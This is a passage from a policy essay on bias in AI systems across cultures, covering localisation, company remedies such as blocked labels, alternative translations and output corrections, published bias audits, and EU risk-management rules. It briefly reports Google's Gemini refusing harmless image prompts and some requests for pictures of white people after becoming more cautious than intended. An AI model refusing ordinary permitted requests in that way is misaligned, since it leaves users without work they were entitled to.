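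How much this minimum rules out depends on which rights it includes. Rawls's short list in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) covers life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and the equal treatment of similar cases. He imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that consults all its people but reserves high political office for Muslims, and he argues that liberal peoples should tolerate it. A model that screened out non-Muslim candidates for those offices could pass Rawls's test, but it would conflict with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives citizens equal access to public service whatever their religion. Rawls, however, was asking when one people may put pressure on another, so a developer can tolerate Kazanistan's law and still refuse to sell the country software to enforce it.

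Longer lists of protected characteristics cover more people but have less support. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not ratified it. The UN committee that oversees the treaty against racial discrimination says the treaty's ban on discrimination by "descent" covers caste, but India disagrees. Human rights treaties also mainly bind governments. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights even where local law is weaker, but the principles are not legally binding.

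Even a long list leaves many of a developer's choices open. It would rule out a model that marks people down for Dalit surnames, but it would not settle whether stories about Indian weddings should match the census, and it would probably not settle the choice between Y and Z. In a separate essay, Gabriel argues that justice requires particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off when it operates in a society's main institutions. That would favour Z, but far more people would dispute it than a ban on penalising people for their surnames. The developer should therefore put the ban in the common minimum and leave the choice between Y and Z to local law and to deployers, who should be given the test results.

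### People who reject their culture's majority view

Once a developer allows local variation, it has to decide whose views count as local. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 70% of people in one and 30% in the other want traditional advice. A single worldwide version suits half of all users, whichever kind of advice it gives. National versions suit 70%, but the other 30% in each country get the majority's preferred advice instead of their own. A setting that each user controls could suit nearly everyone.

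Zhang and colleagues found such minorities in all five countries they studied, and people who disagree with their families may be especially likely to ask a chatbot for advice. A woman in Lucknow, for example, might ask whether to keep her job after she marries. Jeripity Venkata's method counts advice as misaligned if it is more individualist than the Indian average, but that average includes the views of people who would benefit from her staying at home. Okin (1999) argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that the people who speak for a culture are often older men with an interest in its rules about women, and that outsiders should listen to younger women too.

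The usual Western advice may still be wrong for her. If her family might cut her off and she has no other support, an answer that ignored this could harm her. The model should give her accurate information about her options where she lives and leave the decision to her. That takes local knowledge, but it doesn't require the model to side with the local majority.

Adapting answers to nationality can itself be a bias. In Jeripity Venkata's test, stating the user's country generally affected the advice more than changing the language did. The Japanese results suggest that these adjustments can follow a stereotype. If a model gives women more conservative career advice after they say they are Indian, it is treating them differently because of their sex and national origin.

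Unlike the woman in Lucknow, who can at least ask again or change a setting, a Dalit job applicant can't change the settings of an employer's screening model. The common minimum therefore has to protect people in the applicant's position.

### When a government demands a biased output

Some governments require distinctions meant to help disadvantaged groups, as India does with reservations. The treaty against racial discrimination allows temporary measures of this kind, so a developer can build a model that applies them and still meet a human-rights minimum.

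The human-rights minimum excludes any bias that harms a vulnerable group, even if local law makes it compulsory. Suppose an education ministry orders a developer to make its screening model reject teachers from a religious minority. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the developer should look for ways to honour human rights despite the order. If the ministry insists on rejecting teachers because of their religion, the developer should turn down the contract.

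Other demands concern what a model tells people. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the country's national security adviser. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. The global version would remain available there but would show a notice when local law prohibited an answer. For instance, if a country banned promoting LGBTQ+ content, someone asking about gay rights might see a message that the request violated the law.

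OpenAI published its localisation rules on the same day. Under these rules, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and ChatGPT will tell users what type of information it has left out and why. A notice is better than a silent omission because users learn there is something to look for elsewhere, but a gay teenager in that country still gets no answer. The commitments on balance and notices apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. It is less clear that they would stop a version built for a government from taking that government's side.

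Democracies make demands about content too, as the American purchasing rule on "ideological neutrality" shows.

If a developer refuses a government's demand and leaves the country, the people there lose a useful service and may end up with a more biased one, although Albergotti suggests that some would turn to open models they can run without restrictions. Avoiding this harm can justify staying when the government wants a topic left out and the developer can tell users about the omission. It is a much weaker excuse when the developer's own model would pick out the people to exclude. The developer can often refuse to provide that function without leaving, for example by selling the education ministry a translation tool but not a model for screening teachers.

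## What companies did about biases they could not remove

Governments rarely tell a company what to do about a bias in its product. In most documented cases, engineers or users found the bias, the company failed to remove it or gave up trying, and someone had to decide what to release instead. Companies have responded in four ways, by removing the function, offering several answers, correcting the outputs statistically, or leaving the bias in place and publishing its size.

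The public usually hears of these decisions because a product embarrassed its maker, a regulator sued, or the company wanted credit for its care. If a developer quietly releases a speech recogniser that scores poorly on Glaswegian accents, researchers have nothing to study. The known cases are therefore good evidence of each remedy's drawbacks, but not of how often companies choose it or do nothing.

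### Removing the function

Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that Google launched in May 2018, suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. In January 2018, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the model suggested a follow-up question containing "him", according to Reuters interviews in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), a paper by the feature's engineers, adds that the model suggested "her" for a nurse.

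Adjusting the model is unlikely to fix this, because the sentence doesn't indicate the investor's gender. Suppose 80% of the investors Gmail users write about are men. A model that always suggests "him" is right 80% of the time but wrong about every woman. A model that picks "her" at random in 20% of cases matches the real proportions but is right only 68% of the time, and it is still wrong about 80% of the women.

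Gmail product manager Paul Lambert said that a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds and found none that was both unbiased and useful. The team blocked gendered pronouns in Smart Compose, and Google did the same in Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to messages. The block affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something, and in those cases users only had to type a short word themselves.

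Blocking gendered pronouns was sensible, but Google was slow to explain it. Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist* reports that the block was in place at the launch. Google's technical announcement that month, *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018), mentioned only research into reducing bias in training. Lambert disclosed the block in November. Neither his interview nor the engineers' paper describes the rejected workarounds, so outsiders can't judge whether Google gave up on them too early.

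Blocking pronouns also works better in English than in many other languages. Google was about to add Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French, in which adjectives can reveal a person's gender too. In Spanish, a tired man writes "estoy cansado" and a tired woman writes "estoy cansada", so many of the model's guesses about gender would remain even with pronouns blocked.

Google had used the same remedy in 2015, supposedly as a temporary measure. Soon after it released Google Photos, software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised a proper fix. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (The New York Times, 2023) cites two former employees who said that the training data had contained too few photos of Black people and that too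 few staff had tried the feature before release, both of which Google could have avoided.

Eight years later the reporters searched a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app had nearly the same gap. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labeling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

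Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the "gorilla" label "at least for a while". People seldom need an app to find a gorilla, and labelling a person as one repeats an old racist insult. Her argument holds even for a very accurate classifier. An app that labelled 10 billion pictures of people and made this mistake once in a billion would still make it ten times.

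Blocking a label is a poor reason to stop working on the classifier, because the underlying confusion remains and a similar one can turn up in another product. Years after the Google Photos incident, Google's Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person interviewed by The New York Times. Google fixed that fault before release.

The Museum of Failure's undated page *Google Photos* describes the gorilla block as still in place "nearly a decade later". Google Photos also blocks searches for other reasons. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* reported that a user could find their own photos by searching for "hemp" but not for "cannabis", which they said was legal where they lived.

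Microsoft withdrew a larger set of functions from its Face API, a service that other companies build into their software. These functions guessed a person's gender, age and emotional state from a photograph, as well as features such as facial hair and makeup. Microsoft stopped offering them to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

Activists and academics had criticised face analysis software for years (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*). In the best-known study, from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that Microsoft's software got the gender of 20.8% of darker-skinned women wrong but made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit found that Microsoft had soon cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to about 1.5%, which closed most of the measured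 gap well before the company withdrew the software's gender classification.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* mostly cites problems other than model bias as reasons for retiring tools that guess emotion and gender from faces. Experts disagree on what an emotion is, and the link between facial expressions and feelings varies between regions and groups. Customers could also use the guesses to stereotype people or refuse them a service. More training data would not solve these problems, and a more accurate gender classifier would make it easier for a business to turn women away.

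Microsoft kept the functions for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, its app for blind people. That exception protects users with a strong need only if they use an approved product. A blind person who used another company's app that relied on the Face API could lose the same help.

Microsoft kept selling face recognition itself to customers whose applications it approved. While working with customers, the company found that some errors it had attributed to unfairness came from dark or blurry pictures, which it admitted could be more common in some groups. It released a tool that flags bad images so that users can take another, which let it reduce the bias in those cases without removing any features.

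### Offering several answers

A translator working from Turkish to English can't just leave out pronouns, because Turkish uses "o" for both "he" and "she", while English usually needs one or the other. Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor", and the Turkish for "he or she is a nurse" as "she is a nurse". Kuczmarski (2018) explains in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the service repeated existing gender biases because it gave only one translation per query.

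In December 2018 Google began to show both versions for some queries. Users got feminine and masculine translations of single English words in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and of phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the system handled a Turkish sentence:

1. A classifier judged whether the sentence left the person's gender open.
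2. If it did, the translator produced a feminine, a masculine and a default version.
3. A final check compared the two gendered versions and showed them only if they differed in nothing but gender.

The check was so strict that if one version contained "really" and the other "actually", the user saw only the default. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous and that the system caught around 60% of these, so about 40 in every 1,000 queries would be ambiguous but still get a single translation. Google accepted these misses to avoid showing people bad pairs of translations.

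The method was also hard to extend to more languages. In April 2020 Google replaced it with one that translates first and then rewrites the English sentence with the other gender (Johnson, 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*). Engineers trained the rewriter on millions of sentence pairs made by swapping pronouns. The rewriter works on the English output, so it needs no separate classifier for each source language. Google used it to add Finnish, Hungarian and Persian and to replace the Turkish system. At the same time, Google launched gender-specific translations for English-to-Spanish sentences.

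Google counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the original left open. By that measure, bias in Turkish translations fell by 95%, compared with 60% under the first system. If the old translator had always chosen a gender, about 5 in 100 ambiguous sentences would still get only one version. About 3% of the paired translations the system showed were mistakes.

The old problem remained for users of languages that were not chosen, a criticism that *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) made almost immediately. In mid-2026, Google's help page still listed fewer languages for sentence-level alternatives than for single words, with more "coming soon". The page describes only feminine and masculine versions, so both may be wrong for a non-binary person, although Google said in 2018 that it planned to address non-binary gender.

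Google had begun offering both masculine and feminine Italian translations for single words, but when Google Translate gave only one form, it was still more often masculine. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) put 157 gender-neutral English words through Google Translate and got masculine Italian forms for 91 and feminine forms for 32.

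Savoldi, Papi and colleagues measured the burden this places on users in *What the Harm?* (2024). They had 88 people correct Google's translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German, as someone might when translating their own biography. In each test, participants corrected 250 sentences to refer to women and the same 250 to refer to men, though nobody saw the same sentence twice.

On average, 221 of the 250 sentences needed changes to refer to a woman, and 64 needed changes to refer to a man. The feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The feminine versions also needed about three times as much editing according to the averages in the results table, or four times according to the summary. When the English contained a clue such as "she", the extra time shrank to 36%. Most participants were professional translators. The researchers chose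 sentences that always required a gender, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary text. Still, the usual automatic scores did not reflect the difference in effort, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the bias.

Offering two answers works well in translation because the user often has information that the model lacks. A woman translating her own CV can easily pick the right version. But an employer who saw both Y's and Z's assessments of an applicant would be no better off, because employers use such models when they don't know who is suitable.

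The interface can offer alternatives for more than gender. Sheets (2026) announced in February that Google Translate would offer alternative wordings of idioms and colloquial phrases, with advice on when to use each. Similar advice could help users choose between forms of address that depend on age or rank.

### Correcting outputs statistically

Part of the bias in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came from a safety measure. OpenAI had filtered explicit images out of the training data, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the remaining images sometimes drew fewer women. The company later explained that the images removed for sexual content disproportionately showed women. It reduced the side effect by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

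DALL·E 2 still produced other stereotypes. In examples that OpenAI published, the prompt "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" only women. In July 2022 the company added a correction for prompts that described a person without giving their race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users in an internal test were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

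OpenAI did not explain how it diversified DALL-E 2's images, but users soon worked it out. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, entered an unfinished prompt for a person holding a sign "that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The system had evidently added words to the end of the prompt. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reports that a spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI was adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

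Using the world's population as the benchmark treats every user alike but matches few users' surroundings. Fewer than one person in five lives in Africa, so a user in Nairobi who asked for a firefighter would mostly get people who look unlike the firefighters there. The correction may also have made the generator worse at following instructions. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that Max Woolf, a data scientist who tried the updated model, thought so and that other users told him they had the same problem, but the article gives no measurements.

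Critics at the time objected to the secrecy as much as to the method. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without transparency, people would always speculate about what a company had done and whether it could have done better.

OpenAI was more open about the next version. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) states that the uncorrected model tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and leaned towards a Western point of view. ChatGPT rewrote vague requests into detailed ones before passing them to DALL·E 3, and OpenAI told it to describe more varied people. OpenAI warned that rewriting can change what the user meant. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI also conceded that the mix might not match the population of "every, or even any" culture.

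The card also shows how much improvement OpenAI turned down. Its engineers scored several set-ups on how well they varied the people in vague requests:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Adjusted for diversity (released) | None | 64.0 |
| Adjusted for diversity | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Adjusted for diversity | Specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

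The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but the released version achieved about a fifth of the best version's improvement (3.2 points out of 16.3). OpenAI gave speed, performance and user experience as its reasons. It could therefore have avoided the remaining bias, but decided that doing so wasn't worth a slower product. Few companies document a trade-off this clearly, though the card doesn't include how many seconds the better version would have added.

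Later products would need the same comparison, because a correction that works for one design may not work for another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that image generation in GPT-4o is part of the language model itself.

**Gemini's pictures of people.** Google tried a similar correction in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini had just gained the ability to draw people. Users found that Gemini drew historical figures as the wrong race, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and refused some requests for pictures of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that complaints of "woke" bias spread quickly, with Elon Musk among the critics. Google stopped Gemini from drawing any people within weeks of adding the feature.

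Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering when Smart Compose stopped suggesting gendered pronouns, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google's users live all over the world, he wrote, so someone who asks for football players probably wants to see a range of people. But Google's adjustments did not account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Because of these mistakes, users could not generate any pictures of people for about six months, even ordinary ones such as somebody walking a dog. Google restored the feature in late August 2024 with a new image model, at first only for paying users in English.

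**Meta's housing advertisements.** In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that steered housing ads towards or away from people partly because of characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled at once. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it later called the Variance Reduction System, to correct who saw the ads.

Once enough people have seen a housing ad, this system compares the ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices. It compares them by sex and by estimated race, which Meta infers partly from surnames and postcodes. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the gap is 12 percentage points. The system then adjusts the ad's bids in later auctions for ad space to reduce the gap.

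Meta launched the system in January 2023. By the end of that year, the gap had to be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of the covered housing ads, and no more than 10% by estimated race for 81% of them. These targets are unusual because they quantify the bias that a government would tolerate.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside with real ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that the gaps had narrowed, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people, since ten views by one woman count the same as one view by each of ten women. Its terms would also let Meta close a gap by showing ads to fewer people in the favoured group. The researchers designed an alternative that narrowed the gaps for less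 money, which suggests that the extra cost to advertisers was avoidable.

The settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026 and does not require Meta to keep the system after that date. The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact claims.

### Why one correction survived and another did not

OpenAI kept its correction for DALL-E 2, while Google had to switch off a whole feature. Their methods were too similar to explain the different outcomes. OpenAI's rule covered any prompt about a person that left out race and gender, so it would have applied to a prompt for a German soldier in 1943.

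One difference is that Gemini's mistakes were easier to notice. An unexpected picture of a firefighter is not an error, because the request has no single right answer, but anyone can see when a picture of a wartime German soldier falls outside the fairly narrow range of right answers. Some users also saw Gemini refuse to draw one group while it drew others, which made the problem worse. DALL-E 2 also had far fewer users in July 2022 than Google's chatbot had in 2024, when critics were already looking for political bias in such products.

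Meta's system did not change the content of ads or any answer that a user had asked for, and no single view of an ad could look wrong, so viewers had little to object to and no easy way to notice. Its agreed benchmark was the eligible audience, whereas OpenAI had to choose a benchmark for the whole world. A court could also enforce Meta's targets. The system relied on estimated race, which could be risky for an American employer, but the Justice Department had negotiated the arrangement.

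A developer could use these cases to set limits on a correction before release. The correction should apply only when the request leaves the matter open, and the developer should also test it on requests that don't, such as those for historical scenes, named people and local ceremonies. The story generator from earlier could vary the caste of guests when the user asks for an Indian wedding without giving details, but it should not do so when the user sets the story at a Dalit wedding in a particular village. The developer should also let users see that the correction exists, since a line of text under the picture might have prevented the suspicion that OpenAI's hidden words caused.

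### Leaving the bias and publishing its size

Some biases are too scattered for any of these remedies. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently. Most earlier research concerned people whom a model judges, such as job applicants. But people probably use a chatbot more often to write their own CV than to screen other people's. ChatGPT may also remember a name a user has mentioned. It could give women slightly different answers without any one of them noticing, and those answers could still reinforce a stereotype across hundreds of millions of users.

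OpenAI gave ChatGPT the same requests under different first names and had another language model compare the answers. Using a model for the comparison let the company study patterns in real conversations without people reading the chats. When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user called Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one called William.

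OpenAI reported no overall difference in the quality of the answers. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype occurred in about 0.1% of cases on average, and in up to about 1% for some tasks with older models. Story-writing had the highest rate. A rate of 0.1% is low for any one user, but it would mean 100,000 such cases in 100 million answers.

OpenAI's method has two weaknesses that matter for a model used worldwide. The judging model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about race. The study also used English and groups defined by American categories. It could hardly have detected caste bias, because it varied only first names and in India the surname is usually the stronger clue to caste.

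Companies have also published figures on political slant. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

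It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, homework and code, so the rate among political answers must be much higher. If 1% of answers were political, for instance, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides, such as requests for an essay supporting a policy and an essay opposing it. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each model had answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

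Anthropic used its own model as the judge, which is an obvious weakness, although it released the test for others to repeat and reported that two rivals scored higher than Claude. A harder problem is that the test measures equal treatment, not accuracy. A model that defends both sides of a dispute equally well gets a perfect score even if one side has the facts wrong.

Public ratings are less flattering. In a study released earlier in 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left. These were mostly older models, and the perceived slant may partly reflect the raters' own views. But a company that wants users to trust its model can't dismiss their perceptions.

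All three tests of slant used American politics. "Liberal" means something else in France, and an Indian user might care more about how a model writes about Hindu nationalism than how it writes about American gun laws. The companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline. The companies also have a commercial reason to publish good scores, because the models American agencies buy now have to be "ideologically neutral".

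### Who loses under each remedy

| Remedy | Who loses | How visible the loss is | How easily the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | Everyone who used it, especially people with no substitute | Low, unless the company announces it | Easy to switch back on, but few people press for it |
| Offer several answers | Users in languages the company leaves out, and people whom no option fits | High where it works, low elsewhere | Easy, and users can ignore it |
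| Correct the outputs | People whose requests the system changes, or who pay for the change | Low until an obvious mistake appears | Easy to switch off, harder to repair |
| Publish the size | The people who already bear the bias | High for those who read the report, low for everyone else | Nothing to reverse, and the bias remains |

Removing a feature spreads a small loss over many people instead of leaving a large one with a few. This is worthwhile for a pronoun or a gorilla label, but not for a speech recogniser, because withdrawing it over its mistakes with Glaswegian speech would also take it away from people who can't type. Companies also tend to leave a feature out after the reason for removing it has gone. Google could have restored the gorilla label whenever its classifier became good enough, but another mistake would have drawn press coverage that a missing label rarely gets.

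Showing several answers is the best choice when the user knows which one is right and no one else bears the consequences. This takes more engineering than blocking answers, so companies do it first for languages with many users. Speakers of smaller languages wait longest, although their grammar may raise the same problem.

Statistical correction can affect far more outputs than the other remedies, and the developer has to choose a target for all those outputs. Meta's case went more smoothly because the law set the target and outsiders checked the results. A developer with neither a legal target nor outside checks should expect to defend its choice in public, preferably before users discover the correction themselves.

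Publishing a figure for the remaining bias is the easiest response for the company, but it doesn't directly help the people affected. It is fair only if somebody can act on the figure. A buyer of hiring model Y who learns that it misses more of the suitable people in group B can give a work test to applicants just below the cut-off. A ChatGPT user who reads that one answer in a thousand contains a stereotype can't tell which answer it is, so the company has to do the follow-up work itself.

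## Recording the decision and setting the conditions for reopening it

OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 disclosed that the company had passed over a less biased version because it was slower. Most decisions of this kind leave no such record. Two years later, the engineers have moved on, the users have changed, and nobody can tell whether the original reasons still hold. Bambauer and Zarsky want companies to write down their reasons. A useful record also specifies when someone must review those reasons.

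### A sample entry for model Y

Suppose the hiring developer decides to keep selling model Y to some employers, although model Z misses fewer suitable people in group B. Groups A and B are ethnic groups, and separate tests on American and Canadian applicants gave the same figures. A complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry of 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Bias and its size | Y misses 60 of 200 suitable people in group B (30%) and 100 of 500 in group A (20%). Allowing for sampling error, the true gap is probably between 3 and 17 points. The selection ratio is 0.36. |
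| Who bears it | Suitable applicants in group B, often the same people at every employer that uses Y |
| Alternatives tried | X misses 40% in group B and is less accurate. Z misses 20% in both groups but selects 50 more unsuitable people than Y. |
| Legal position | United States: approved, if the employer has evidence that Y predicts good work. Canada: approved, if applicants with foreign qualifications can take a work test instead. EU: not approved; Z is on sale there. India: not approved, because nobody has tested Y for caste bias. |
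| Reason for acceptance | Approved only for employers with a fixed number of interview places. With 680 places, Y finds 540 suitable people. A lottery among those Z selects would find about 508. |
| Person responsible | The head of hiring products, who can stop sales. A panel of applicants agreed to the use with fixed places and rejected any other. |
| Notice | Employers receive this entry and a work test for everyone just below the cut-off. Applicants learn that a model screens them and how to ask for a human review. |
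| Reopening | On 11 January 2028, when approval lapses unless the head of hiring products renews it. Earlier if (1) more than 40 of 400 rejected applicants from group B pass a yearly work test, (2) a model at least as accurate as Y misses under 25% of suitable people in group B, (3) an employer uses Y without a fixed number of places, (4) the law changes in either country, or (5) the developer changes any model that Y relies on. |

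The restriction to fixed places matters because the reason for choosing Y applies only when places are fixed. Under the lottery, choosing Z gains five suitable people in group B but loses 37 in group A, so Z is better only if missing someone in group B is more than seven times as bad as missing someone in group A. If the entry read only "Y is more accurate", employers would be free to use Y even where they could interview everyone Z selects.

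The yearly work test is needed because an employer can't learn how many suitable people it rejected without testing some of them. Y rejects 820 people in group B, 60 of them suitable, so a random sample of 400 of those rejected should contain about 29 suitable people. Finding 40 would suggest that Y now misses about 37% of suitable people in the group. If nothing had changed, chance alone would set off this alarm about once in 50 years.

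A general-purpose model needs many entries, each as narrow as "links Jewish characters with finance in English short stories", so that the next tester can repeat the test.

### What Article 9 of the AI Act requires

EU law will make part of this record compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the current text, requires developers of high-risk systems to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life and review it regularly. They must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

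In practice, the developer judges whether risks are acceptable under Article 9, which does not specify who should. For hiring software, the developer also certifies its own compliance. A regulator can disagree later. While the law was still a draft, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that acceptability is a value judgment, so regulators and the people affected should have a say in it. The final article does not require this.

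The standard is also unclear. The Commission first proposed reducing risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, calling the Commission's wording unworkable because it didn't allow companies to consider cost and might tempt them to be dishonest about where they stopped. "Technically feasible" is less strict than the original wording, but it still doesn't mention cost.

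This matters for Y. Z already exists, so missing fewer people in group B is plainly feasible. An employer's wasted interviews are a weak excuse under Article 9 because they don't put anyone's health, safety or rights at risk. A developer has a better argument when the number of places is fixed, because Z would then wrongly reject more people in total. The developer could also point out that Article 9 calls for balancing the Act's requirements, which include accuracy.

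Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving technical information. A warning to deployers can reduce the harm from almost any known bias, so few would fall outside the article, and even a gap that follows from different base rates would probably be covered.

### Discrimination under a product-safety rule

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to help developers comply. Their May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management*, builds on product safety and treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. This calculation works for a drill that might injure its user, but it can miss discrimination, which is identified by comparing people.

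Under Y, a suitable applicant has a 23% chance of wrongful rejection (160 of 700). If another model missed 114 suitable people in group A and 46 in group B, the chance would still be 23% and each rejection would be just as severe, but the gap between the groups would almost disappear. A developer who listed only "wrongful rejection" as a hazard would score the two models equally, so the record needs a separate entry for the gap.

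The draft includes an annex on fundamental rights, part of which covers setting criteria for interferences with those rights, but the annex is for information only. Article 9 refers to fundamental rights, which in the EU include freedom from discrimination. A table in *It's complicated* (2025) shows that, among the requirements for high-risk systems, only the article on data mentions discrimination by name. A developer's finding that a risk is acceptable doesn't bind a court hearing a discrimination claim.

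### When the duty starts

The final amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpone Article 9 to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and the other sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

Systems already on the market when the duty starts are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage a developer from narrowing the gap in Y. If it had put Y on sale in the EU before December 2027, it could keep selling Y to private employers without an Article 9 process, but rebuilding Y might trigger the full set of duties. Employers would still be liable under ordinary discrimination law.

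### What the voluntary guidance asks for

The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework calls for organisations to document the risks that remain after treatment, communicate and monitor them, and compare them with a stated tolerance. NIST deliberately left organisations, communities and regulators to set that tolerance.

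IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is more specific about bias. It calls for developers to keep a "bias profile" throughout a system's life, recording who the system affects, how well the data represent them, which risks the developer found, and how the developer will detect later changes in the data. Of these documents, it is the closest to the sample entry, but it too prescribes a process without setting a maximum gap.

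The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe ways to measure bias in technical report 24027, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023). Their specification 12791 covers treating "unwanted" bias in models that classify people or predict numbers. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, point out that the specification avoids the contested question of what bias is. They doubt that standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical, have the legitimacy to answer it.

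Someone has to decide which bias is unwanted. According to its abstract, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new European draft on managing bias, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. That phrase does not mention applicants, although they bear most of the harm.

The European risk management draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set an acceptable level. Its public enquiry in Germany closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that once the standard is final, developers who follow it should be presumed to comply. That presumption could rest on a risk limit the developer chose for itself.

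The lack of a common number is defensible, because a universal minimum selection ratio of 0.8 would ban even a perfect model in the hiring example. But if each developer sets its own limit, somebody independent should check that the limit is serious, and none of this guidance guarantees such a check.

### Four conditions for a legitimate decision

Health insurers faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because they can't pay for every treatment and reasonable people disagree about whom to help first. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that such decisions can be legitimate if the process meets four conditions. The decision-maker must publish its reasons. Those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised. Something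 must enforce the first three conditions.

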